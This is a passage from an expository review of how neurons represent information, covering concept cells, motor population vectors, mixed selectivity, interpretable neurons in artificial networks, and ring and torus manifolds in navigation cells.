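Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of the cat remain the best evidence for treating the single neuron as a unit of representation. Each cell responded to an edge at a preferred angle in one small part of the visual field. When Hubel and Wiesel pushed an electrode straight down through the cortex, the cells they recorded all preferred about the same angle. When they pushed it in at a slant, the preferred angle changed in small steps. This arrangement in columns strengthened the evidence that the cells represent orientation. An experimenter who varies the angle will always get a tuning curve for angle, but varying the angle does not make neighbouring cells prefer similar angles.

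The most specialized neurons were found in people. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from patients with epilepsy, whose surgeons had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find the source of their seizures. Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to very different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object. One cell fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her printed name. Researchers came to call these concept cells because a face and a printed name have no visual property in common.

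A patient sees only about a hundred pictures in a session, though, so a cell that responds to one of them probably also responds to many things the patient wasn't shown. From the response rates, the same group later estimated that each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of the people and things the patient can recognize. Some of the extra responses are understandable, such as the Aniston cell's response to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Vaccari and colleagues regard such highly selective cells as the rare extreme of a continuous range of mixtures, not a separate class.

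### Reaching and the motor cortex

Cells in the motor cortex had much broader preferences. When Georgopoulos and colleagues trained monkeys to reach in different directions, a typical cell fired most for one direction and gradually less for directions further from it, roughly following a cosine. A cell with a baseline of 20 spikes a second that prefers reaches to the right (0 degrees) might fire at 28.7 spikes a second for reaches at both 30 and −30 degrees, so its firing rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

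MacLean and Hatsopoulos, in *Coding in Large-Scale Cortical Populations*, describe how Georgopoulos and colleagues recovered the direction in 1986. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction **u**ᵢ, with a length that depends on its firing rate *r*ᵢ. If we measure the rate from the baseline *b*, the sum of the arrows is the population vector:

**P** = Σ (*r*ᵢ − *b*) **u**ᵢ.

For example, four cells that prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees might fire at 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15 spikes a second during a reach at 30 degrees. Their arrows add up to 17.3 units rightward and 10 units upward, a direction of exactly 30 degrees.

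The method has known weaknesses. If the population contains twice as many cells tuned to left and right as to up and down, the method decodes the same reach as 16 degrees. It also relies on averaging to cancel the noise of single cells, which works less well when that noise is correlated. If every pair of cells has a noise correlation of 0.1, averaging thousands of cells removes no more noise than averaging ten independent ones.

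Ebitz and Hayden count the 1986 study among the roots of the population doctrine, but MacLean and Hatsopoulos class the population vector as a single-neuron code. Each cell has its own preferred direction, and the population vector only pools the information already present in individual cells. On this reading, the study contradicts Barlow's view that a few specialized cells are active while many others are silent, but it keeps the tuning curve as the basic description.

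A harder question was whether direction is what these cells code. Any cell whose rate depends linearly on some arrow-like quantity will have cosine tuning, and during a free reach the hand's velocity, its acceleration and the forces in the arm all vary with direction. In 2000 Emanuel Todorov proposed that motor cortex simply drives muscles. Muscles lose force as they shorten, and lose more the faster they shorten, so to move a hand of mass *m* while pushing with force **F** on something outside, the brain has to send a signal proportional to

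**F** + *m***a** + *c***v** + *k***x**,

where **a**, **v** and **x** are the hand's acceleration, velocity and position, and *c* and *k* describe the muscles' resistance to movement and stretch. In a quick reach against no load, the velocity term is large. A cell that only drives muscles will then look as if it codes the direction and speed of the hand. Researchers who favoured direction coding disputed the model the same year.

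Eberhard Fetz made a more general objection in 1992. A network trained to turn a target into a movement must produce a sensible output, but its intermediate units need not represent force, velocity or any other named physical quantity. Units in such networks had firing patterns like those of real motor cortex cells but did not match any single parameter. Vaccari and colleagues add that motor cells correlate with both high-level features such as trajectory and low-level ones such as joint torque, and that a cell's correlations can change over time. Single-unit recording had produced many tuning curves for motor cells, but no agreement on which variable the cells were tuned to.

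### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory, was even more confusing because many of its cells had mixed selectivity. Vaccari and colleagues trace the term to a 2013 study of this area by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues. Two monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In the recognition task, they then judged whether a test sequence matched the original. In the recall task, they were shown three objects and had to look at the original two in the correct order. There were 24 conditions, from four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks.

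Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 cells from these recordings. One cell fired when object C appeared first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another fired when object A or D appeared second, but only in the recall task and only after C.

Whether such mixing is useful depends on its form. Suppose *A* and *B* are two task variables that can each be 0 or 1. A cell with linear mixed selectivity responds with a weighted sum such as *A* + 2*B*. A linear readout of any number of these cells is also a constant plus a weighted sum of *A* and *B*, so it cannot equal 1 when exactly one variable is 1 and equal 0 in all other cases. Adding a cell that responds to the product *AB* makes this possible, with the readout *A* + *B* − 2*AB*. The added cell has nonlinear mixed selectivity, and each new combination of this kind lets the points in state space spread in another direction.

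Noise makes it hard to count these directions, so Rigotti and colleagues counted how many ways of splitting the conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn. The 24 conditions allow 2²⁴ splits, or nearly 17 million. As the readout received more cells, the number it could learn approached this total, which corresponds to 24 dimensions. A simulated population of cells that each responded to a single variable stayed below eight dimensions. To go beyond 237 cells, Rigotti and colleagues added artificial ones, made by swapping the object labels in the responses of real cells. They checked that the swapping did not itself add dimensions, but using artificial cells still meant assuming that unrecorded cells resemble the recorded ones.

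They also tested what a survey of single cells would miss. They added noise that made each cell's average response the same in both tasks, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. A standard test would then find no cell that preferred either task, but a readout of the population could still identify the task. The readout became more accurate later in the trial, when the monkey had more to remember.

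Errors in the recall task suggest that the monkeys relied on the mixing. The task had 12 conditions, and the dimension was close to 12 on correct trials and clearly lower on error trials. A readout could still identify both objects on error trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. When Rigotti and colleagues subtracted the nonlinear part of each cell's response, the difference in dimension between correct and error trials disappeared. This evidence is correlational, and a lapse of attention could disturb the nonlinear responses and separately cause the error.

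A later paper, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* (2022), reported only limited nonlinear selectivity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, though more in the prefrontal. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a reservoir, a network whose recurrent connections are random and fixed, and found mixed selectivity in about 99.9% of its 1,000 units. Because random connections can produce mixed cells so easily, finding such cells in the brain is weak evidence that the brain needs them.

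There are also reasons to expect mixing when no task requires it. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes reduce decoding errors in general, even when the decoder is not linear. It therefore predicts that the brain will mix even features that no single decision combines. Vaccari and colleagues report that this reliability requires more neurons for the same number of spikes.

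### The dispute over categories

Mixed cells could still come in distinct types. Each neuron can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its sensitivities to task variables, such as the picture, the choice and the reward. If the neurons form categories, the points gather in clumps, and the cells in a clump share a profile, even if that profile is a mixture. Otherwise the points form one continuous cloud. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues distinguish these two cases in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*. A population without categories would be a problem for the neuron doctrine, because no short list of cell types could summarize the population.

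In 2019, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues found that neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in valuing options, fall into distinct groups according to how they respond. They recorded from the cells while trained rats did a task that combined judging a stimulus with weighing rewards, then sorted the cells with a clustering method that didn't rely on any theory of choice. Each group's response profile matched one quantity in a simple model of the decision, such as the rat's confidence. Cells that sent their output to the striatum carried a single one of these quantities. On this account, responses in the frontal cortex had looked disordered because different groups of cells represented variables that the experimenters had not thought to plot.

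The largest test so far gave the opposite result. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) used public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that runs the same experiment in many laboratories. Mice turned a wheel to bring an image to the centre of a screen for a reward. Earlier studies had differed in species, region and task all at once, but this data set allowed a comparison of more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the cortex during one task.

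Within a region, clumps were rare outside the primary sensory areas. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that groups appeared when the team compared cells across the whole cortex. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, which covers the version *Nature* published in 2026, reports that a cell's responses were also a good guide to its region. Lorenzo Posani compares the result to a map of voters in which districts lean clearly one way or another but opinions within each district are mixed. Regions with less specialized cells also had higher-dimensional activity, as Rigotti's results would suggest.

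Part of the disagreement may come from which cells earlier experimenters recorded and reported. Liam Paninski, one of Posani's co-authors, told The Transmitter that a single electrode can pick up a strongly selective cell and miss its quieter neighbours, which respond to a wider range of things. Stefano Fusi, another co-author, says that neuroscientists long discarded neurons whose responses they could not understand. Both kinds of selection make specialised neurons seem more common than they are.

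A task with few variables can also exaggerate selectivity. Vaccari and colleagues point out that a cell may look selective only because nobody has varied the other things it responds to. Such a task can also miss real categories, since a category that depends on confidence won't show up if the task doesn't measure confidence. The wheel task is simpler than the rats' task, and the rat study covered one region of one species, so both results could be correct. But data from 43 regions are much better evidence about the typical cortical cell than data from one, and they favour mixtures outside the early sensory areas.

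Some cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, respond mainly to faces and are among the clearest examples of specialized neurons. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that these cells first use a code suited to detecting a face, then switch together to one suited to telling faces apart. A tuning curve averaged over the whole response mixes the two codes and may not describe either one accurately.

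### Shared axes across brains and networks

A brain without categories could still have neuron axes that matter. One way to test this is to compare individuals. If only the geometry of a code matters, as the rotation argument suggests, two brains could have the same manifold but unrelated tuning curves. Many standard comparisons ignore tuning, so they would miss the difference. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked whether tuning is arbitrary in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*.

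Khosla and colleagues paired each unit in one system with its closest match in another and scored how well the pairs agreed. They then rotated one system's state space at random and scored the pairs again. A drop in the score would mean that the two systems shared axes as well as geometry. They found shared axes in both vision and hearing, and in both brains and convolutional networks, the kind of artificial network most often used for images. The axes of trained networks also partly aligned with those of brains.

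The human data came from brain scans, in which the smallest measured element pools the activity of many thousands of neurons. A shared axis in these data corresponds to a patch of tissue, so for brains the result is more direct evidence for preferred axes than for the single cell as the unit of representation. In an artificial network, the measured elements are individual neurons.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes that each neuron's nonlinearity, the source of a privileged basis, makes some axes more useful than others for the task. This is an alternative to the idea that brains have axes for faces, places and food because those things matter to humans. The paper notes that artificial networks, for which none of them matters, also contain neurons selective for classes of object. Sharing an axis is a weaker property than having one meaning, since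 two networks could share a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

### Polysemantic neurons, 2020 to 2023

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, so they don't miss the ones that are rarely active. They still have to choose the inputs and decide whether those that activate a neuron belong together. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which car detection appeared to spread from one neuron into several that otherwise detected dogs. The standard example of polysemanticity became a different image-model neuron, which fired for the faces of cats as well as for car fronts.

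Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret, and Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 to that effect. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that used one language model to explain the neurons of another found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Findings like these persuaded much of the field to give up on neurons and look for learned directions, mostly with sparse autoencoders.

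Polysemantic neurons were weaker evidence for superposition than they seemed. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that rotation alone can produce them. If two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features at 0.71 of full strength. The features still don't overlap, and a linear readout recovers both perfectly.

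Work on neurons continued alongside the autoencoders. In January 2026 Arora and colleagues used neurons to trace circuits, and later interventions tested those circuits. The same month, *NeuronScope* (2026) still treated many neurons as polysemantic and attributed poor explanations partly to the practice of writing one description for each neuron. A single description becomes vague when it has to cover several unrelated patterns. To address this, *NeuronScope* used a group of AI agents to refine the descriptions against the neuron's activations.

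### The return to the neuron in 2026

Cammarata's essay of October 2026 reversed the conclusion that the 2020 work had encouraged. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but kept its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, the smaller models had neurons for broader categories. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. The superposition account predicts that a network with too few neurons will store unrelated things together, so these results are real evidence against that account for image models. Cammarata also withdrew the car-and-dog example, because no later neuron read out the combination that was supposed to represent the car.

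For language models, Cammarata's estimates concern neuron poles. Neurons in most current language models are gated, which means that each computes two weighted sums of its input **x** and multiplies them:

*a* = SiLU(**g**·**x**) × (**u**·**x**).

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, so the first factor is a gate that stays close to zero unless **g**·**x** is positive. The second factor can have either sign, so an open gate can give a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation. These two poles can have different functions. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a partial counterpart in the brain. Some cells in V4, an intermediate visual area, respond in a graded way along an axis from the images that excite them most to those that excite them least, and both ends are informative.

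In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata notes that these figures depend heavily on the activation threshold. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, so counting weak activations adds jobs. Tool errors can also make a neuron appear to have more jobs. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs because a tool that examined only the preceding text missed that the neuron often fired when the next word was "boat".

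Many of the offshoots develop from one another during training, a pattern Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training would call it polysemantic. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with the Aniston cell that also responded to Lisa Kudrow, because they can seldom watch a cell acquire its preferences. But counting every such chain as one function is lenient, since a determined observer can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. A record of how the neuron developed helps by limiting which chains count.

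The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things. The OpenAI project scored how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activations, while Cammarata counts jobs, in a different model and with better tools. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers a closer comparison because it tested written descriptions directly.

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP into many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts in each layer have a total of 4,096 neurons. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of these activations for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

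They then sorted each neuron's strong activations into "modes", according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The multiple patterns that *NeuronScope* treats as polysemanticity could appear here as a few modes, and some of the disagreement is about terminology.

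The descriptions did well on three tests. A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which even a crude description can rule out. The judge also estimated a neuron's strong activations token by token, and replacing the real values with these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Finally, text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

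### How many neurons a token needs

The 2.9% result came from one model. On November 28, inneratom-ai reported tests of 23 others and near relatives, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The tests measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router and use every neuron for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token grew about twentyfold.

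| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so the 286,000 neurons that matter for one token average about 4,600 per layer. That is almost as many as the 5,376 coordinates of the residual stream, which are each layer's raw input. A list of those neurons may still be easier to understand than the raw input, but only if the neurons have meanings, and sparsity cannot establish that they do.

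Two of inneratom-ai's other findings concern mixture-of-experts models. First, Tigges and colleagues did not prune the one expert that is active on every token. If its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a better ranking lowers this to 12%. Second, the strongest activations of expert neurons fall on few distinct tokens, but each neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Some of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand, much as a visual neuron looks more specialized if the experimenter has already removed most kinds of picture. This explanation may not apply to the Goodfire model, whose router depends less on the token's identity.

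None of this tests the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, though inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to do so. The choice of text also limits the evidence. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that researchers want interpretability most for unfamiliar situations, and proposes testing the neurons on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Vaccari and colleagues' warning about insufficiently tested cells applies almost unchanged, because a neuron with one job in ordinary text may have others elsewhere.

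### What activates a neuron and what it contributes

Most of the evidence so far, such as tuning curves, pictures that excite a cell and texts that activate an artificial neuron, describes what makes a unit fire. A unit also affects whatever receives its output, and this effect can differ widely from what makes the unit fire.

In a transformer, any number of unrelated inputs can activate an MLP neuron, but its contributions are all positive or negative multiples of its fixed output vector **w**, so they lie on one line. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" both when a prompt asks about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when one asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. The usual test classifies this neuron as polysemantic because software and scripture are unrelated inputs, even though its output has the same function in both cases. An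 automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap were judging contributions in this way when they found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

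A neuron passes this test more easily than the older one because firing on unrelated inputs does not count against it. Since **w** is fixed, the neuron makes the same contribution whatever caused it to fire. Later layers may also use different parts of **w** in different contexts. The 1% figure is therefore compatible with the 2023 finding that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs. A researcher can use contributions to study why a model produced a word, but detecting only dangerous text requires neurons that fire only on such text. When Shone and Dunlap used both inputs and outputs to choose neurons as detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

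In 1988 the neuroscientists Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network to compute the curvature of surfaces from their shading. Some of its units had receptive fields like those of Hubel and Wiesel's cells, and an experimenter would have called them bar or edge detectors, although the network's task was to find curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski argued that a unit's function depends on its projective field, the effect it has on later units, as well as on its receptive field.

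Projective fields are hard to measure in a brain. The motor cortex is an exception, because some of its cells connect directly to the spinal neurons that move muscles. Experimenters can find such a cell's muscle field, the set of muscles it influences, by averaging the muscles' electrical activity after each of its spikes. MacLean and Hatsopoulos report that pairs of these cells with similar muscle fields tend to fire more synchronously than pairs with different ones. For most cells elsewhere in the cortex, a tuning curve describes only what the cell responds to.

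## Evidence from recording whole populations

A tuning curve is an average over many trials, so it hides the differences between them. To see the state of a population at a single moment, experimenters have to record many neurons at once. They now do this with silicon probes that carry hundreds of electrical contacts, or with microscopes that detect fluorescence when cells fire. They have found the clearest manifolds in the brain's navigation system, where theorists had predicted the shapes years before anyone could look for them.

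### A ring that persists in sleep

The ring attractor model predicts that head direction cells will keep their joint activity on a ring even when the animal has no cues about which way it is facing. In 2019 Rishidev Chaudhuri, Ila Fiete and colleagues tested this with recordings from the thalamus of seven mice. The populations were small (37, 22 and 10 cells in three of the animals), but they included every recorded cell, whatever its tuning. The spike counts in each bin of about a tenth of a second gave one point in the state space, and the points from a foraging mouse formed a single ring. The ring was so convoluted that PCA often failed to show it.

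Chaudhuri and colleagues then fitted a curve through the ring, without using the measured head direction, and treated position along it as an angle. This angle closely matched the direction the mouse was facing, apart from an arbitrary starting point and choice of clockwise or counterclockwise. It also accounted for more of the covariation between neurons than measured head direction did (about 94% versus about 75% in one recording). One possible reason is that a mouse's internal estimate of its direction is sometimes wrong.

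The waking ring alone is weak evidence for an attractor. A head can only turn through a circle, so cells driven entirely by the senses would trace a ring too. Sleep is a better test. During rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, activity stayed on essentially the same ring and wandered around it at random, and when it strayed from the ring, it tended to return. It wandered 20 to 50 times faster than it would in a matching model with independent noise in each cell. This suggests that the noise entered through the inputs that normally move the bump of activity when the animal turns.

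In non-REM sleep the ring became a cone, with the waking ring as its rim. The cone's second dimension was the overall firing rate, which rose and fell slowly. The activity of the same cells can therefore lie on a one-dimensional manifold in one brain state and a two-dimensional one in another.

### How persistent homology recognises a shape

People can't see a ring in a 37-dimensional space directly, and projecting the data into two dimensions can create a ring or hide one. Researchers therefore use persistent homology, a method from topology that counts the holes in a cloud of points.

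A barcode describes the holes in a set of data points. To compute it, we place a small ball on every point and enlarge all the balls together. As they grow, the balls merge and sometimes surround an empty region, which is a hole. The hole disappears once the balls fill it. Each bar in the barcode records the range of radii over which one hole exists. Chance gaps between points give short bars, while a hole that belongs to the underlying shape gives a long one.

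For example, if 12 points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring balls touch and close the loop when their radius reaches 0.26. The balls fill the centre when their radius reaches 1, so the bar runs from 0.26 to 1. It would start at 0.5 with six points and at 0.87 with three, so a real ring can look like a chance gap if there are too few samples.

Holes come in several kinds, and counting each kind separately distinguishes the simplest shapes:

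| Shape | Connected pieces | Loops | Enclosed cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has one loop around the central hole, another around the tube, and a cavity inside the tube. The numbers of loops and cavities stay the same if the surface stretches or crumples, as long as it does not tear or touch itself, so the method suits manifolds whose embedding dimension is much higher than their intrinsic dimension.

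### The torus of grid cells

A grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Grid cells belong to groups called modules. Cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation, but their lattices are shifted by different amounts. When a rat walks one full spacing along the lattice, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate, so the population returns to its earlier state. The same happens along a second direction, 60 degrees from the first. Because the population's activity repeats along these two independent directions, its states form a torus.

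In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) used Neuropixels silicon probes to look for this torus in three rats. They recorded 7,671 units, found six modules and analysed 65 to 149 grid cells from each. They reduced each module's activity to six principal components and computed its barcode. All six barcodes had the four long bars of a torus, and these bars were longer than any in 1,000 versions of the data with the cells' spike times shifted.

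As with the ring, the stronger evidence came from conditions in which the animal's surroundings did not provide the shape. On a track shaped like a wagon wheel, the lattices of individual cells became distorted, but the torus remained. It also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Each cell kept roughly the same place on the torus: between waking and REM sleep, the centre of its patch moved by 31.5 degrees on average, compared with about 136 degrees for randomly matched cells. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* later reported the torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, so the animals need not move in two dimensions to produce it.

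An analysis can fail to detect a torus for reasons that have little to do with the circuit. Gardner and colleagues found no torus during sleep in a module with only 72 cells, and in another module it appeared during slow-wave sleep only when they restricted the analysis to one class of cells that fire in bursts. Simulations in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* confirm that detection depends on the number of neurons. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, found that rhythmic fluctuations in firing are also key to making the torus appear.

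These results are the best evidence that neural manifolds exist, but they do not favour manifolds over tuning curves, because both populations consist of cleanly tuned cells. Nearly every grid cell was active at a single place on the torus. Gardner and colleagues had also selected the cells by their tuning. They sorted cells into modules by their spatial firing patterns and left out those that also responded to head direction, because the extra tuning might distort the torus.

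In the head-direction system, an experimenter can recover tuning curves from the manifold by plotting each cell's firing rate against position on the ring. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* did this for another brain area and obtained the same curves as when using the animal's real head direction, for both head direction cells and fast-spiking inhibitory cells. Population recordings also show that the cells keep their relations to one another when the outside variable is absent. A single-unit recording from a sleeping animal could not show this, because there would be nothing to plot the cell's activity against.

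### The same patterns across tasks

Motor cortex is a harder case, because decades of single-unit work had not established which variable its cells are tuned to. In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) asked whether the population was more consistent than its cells. They recorded 45 to 91 units at a time in three monkeys that performed several wrist tasks or two grasping tasks. The activity of individual units changed a great deal from one task to another, with correlations between tasks averaging 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks.

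For each task, Gallego and colleagues used PCA to find a flat 12-dimensional space that captured about 73% of the variance. They compared these spaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If two spaces are identical, all their principal angles are zero.

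The first three angles averaged 8, 11 and 15 degrees across all comparisons. Surrogate data that kept the original structure over time and across targets, but not across neurons, gave thresholds of 31, 39 and 45 degrees. Projecting one task's activity onto another task's space preserved 83% of the variance that its own space captured.

In this study "manifold" means a flat space fitted by PCA, so the result is not evidence about curvature or intrinsic dimension. It shows that the directions in which the cells vary together are more consistent than the time course of any one cell. The tasks were fairly similar, though, since all of them used the hand and wrist.

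### The same patterns across years and animals

Implanted electrodes gradually lose some cells and pick up others, which causes problems for devices that decode movements from brain activity. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, studied six monkeys that repeated the same reaching task over about 20 to 750 days. They recorded roughly 100 neurons at a time in premotor, motor or somatosensory cortex, the last of which processes touch and the sense of limb position.

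They reduced each day's activity to a few dimensions with PCA and aligned the days with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations that make two sets of signals as similar as possible. In one monkey's motor cortex, the aligned trajectories from different days were 93% as similar as trajectories from two halves of the same day. Without alignment, the figure was 38%. A decoder trained on one day predicted hand speed on later days almost as well as a newly trained decoder.

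Much of the apparent change in single-cell tuning came from the electrodes picking up different cells, so the experiment does not show that the manifold stays the same while the tuning of single cells changes. In the ring of cosine-tuned neurons, for example, the activity of any adequate sample of cells traces an ellipse, and a linear transformation turns one sample's ellipse into another's. The alignment would therefore succeed even if the samples had no cell in common and no cell ever changed its tuning.

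The alignment was much worse, however, on surrogate data in which the researchers had distorted the trajectories nonlinearly, even though the distorted data still separated the eight reach targets. The neural activity must therefore have preserved more specific structure from day to day than one cluster per target.

In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) used the same alignment to compare different animals. Aligned activity from three monkeys was nearly as similar between animals as between two sets of trials from one animal. A decoder trained on one monkey could predict another's hand movements. The match held while monkeys planned a reach without moving, so feedback from the moving arm cannot fully explain it. Safaie and colleagues also found a match between mice, in both the motor cortex and the striatum, an evolutionarily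 much older structure beneath the cortex. The match was weaker than in the monkeys, whose movements were more uniform.

The match also depended on behaviour, as two monkeys performing the same task had more similar neural trajectories than one monkey performing two related tasks. This is consistent with the 2018 results, because activity can follow different trajectories through the same flat space.

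Safaie and colleagues attribute the similarity to brain circuits that evolution has constrained in the same way within a species. To test whether identical behaviour requires identical activity, they trained recurrent networks on the monkeys' task with a penalty for resembling a set of ordinary networks. The penalised networks made nearly the same movements with different internal trajectories, so behaviour alone does not force a match. But their activity matched the ordinary networks' more closely as the penalty was weakened, even though the networks started from different random weights and shared no evolved wiring. Ordinary training on the same task may be enough to produce much of the similarity found in animals.

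Alignment also removes any information about how the manifold lies relative to the neuron axes. The stability studies therefore cannot show that those axes are arbitrary, and their results are compatible with Khosla and colleagues' evidence of shared axes in vision and hearing.

### High-dimensional activity in the visual cortex

All the manifolds described so far had few dimensions. The main evidence for high-dimensional activity comes from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), by Carsen Stringer and colleagues. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images. They showed each image twice and kept only the variance that recurred in both presentations, which removed most of the noise. The variance of the *n*th principal component was proportional to 1/*n*.

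A power law of this kind has no natural cut-off. If it holds exactly over 2,800 components, the first 10 contain 34% of the variance, the first 100 contain 61%, and the first 1,000 contain 88%. Natural images also follow a power law, but the one in the neural responses persisted when the researchers removed the one in the images.

Stringer and colleagues also proved that a smooth code could not have variances that decline much more slowly. The ring shows why. When the stimulus is an angle, the principal components are waves that repeat *p* times per turn, with variance λₚ. A wave that repeats *p* times changes *p* times as fast as one that repeats once, so the squared speed at which the population's state changes with the angle is proportional to

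1²λ₁ + 2²λ₂ + 3²λ₃ + …

If λₚ is proportional to *p*^−α, this sum is finite only when α is greater than 3. Otherwise a tiny change in the angle could cause a disproportionately large change in the activity. For stimuli that vary in *d* dimensions, the same reasoning gives α > 1 + 2/*d*. Natural images vary in many dimensions, so the lower limit on α is only slightly above 1, and the measured code is about as high-dimensional as a smooth code can be.

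*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found a similar power law in 166 neurons from macaques, and *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found one in people that spans nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions. The exact law for mice is less certain. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, by Pospisil and Pillow, used better statistical estimates and found that two power laws fit the mouse data better than one, with the later components declining faster than Stringer and colleagues had thought.

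In 2024, Jason Manley, Alipasha Vaziri and colleagues imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. The number of dimensions they could measure reliably grew with the number of neurons, without levelling off. About half the variance lay in 16 dimensions that correlated with the animal's behaviour. The rest was spread over a growing number of dimensions with no immediate connection to behaviour or to what the animal sensed.

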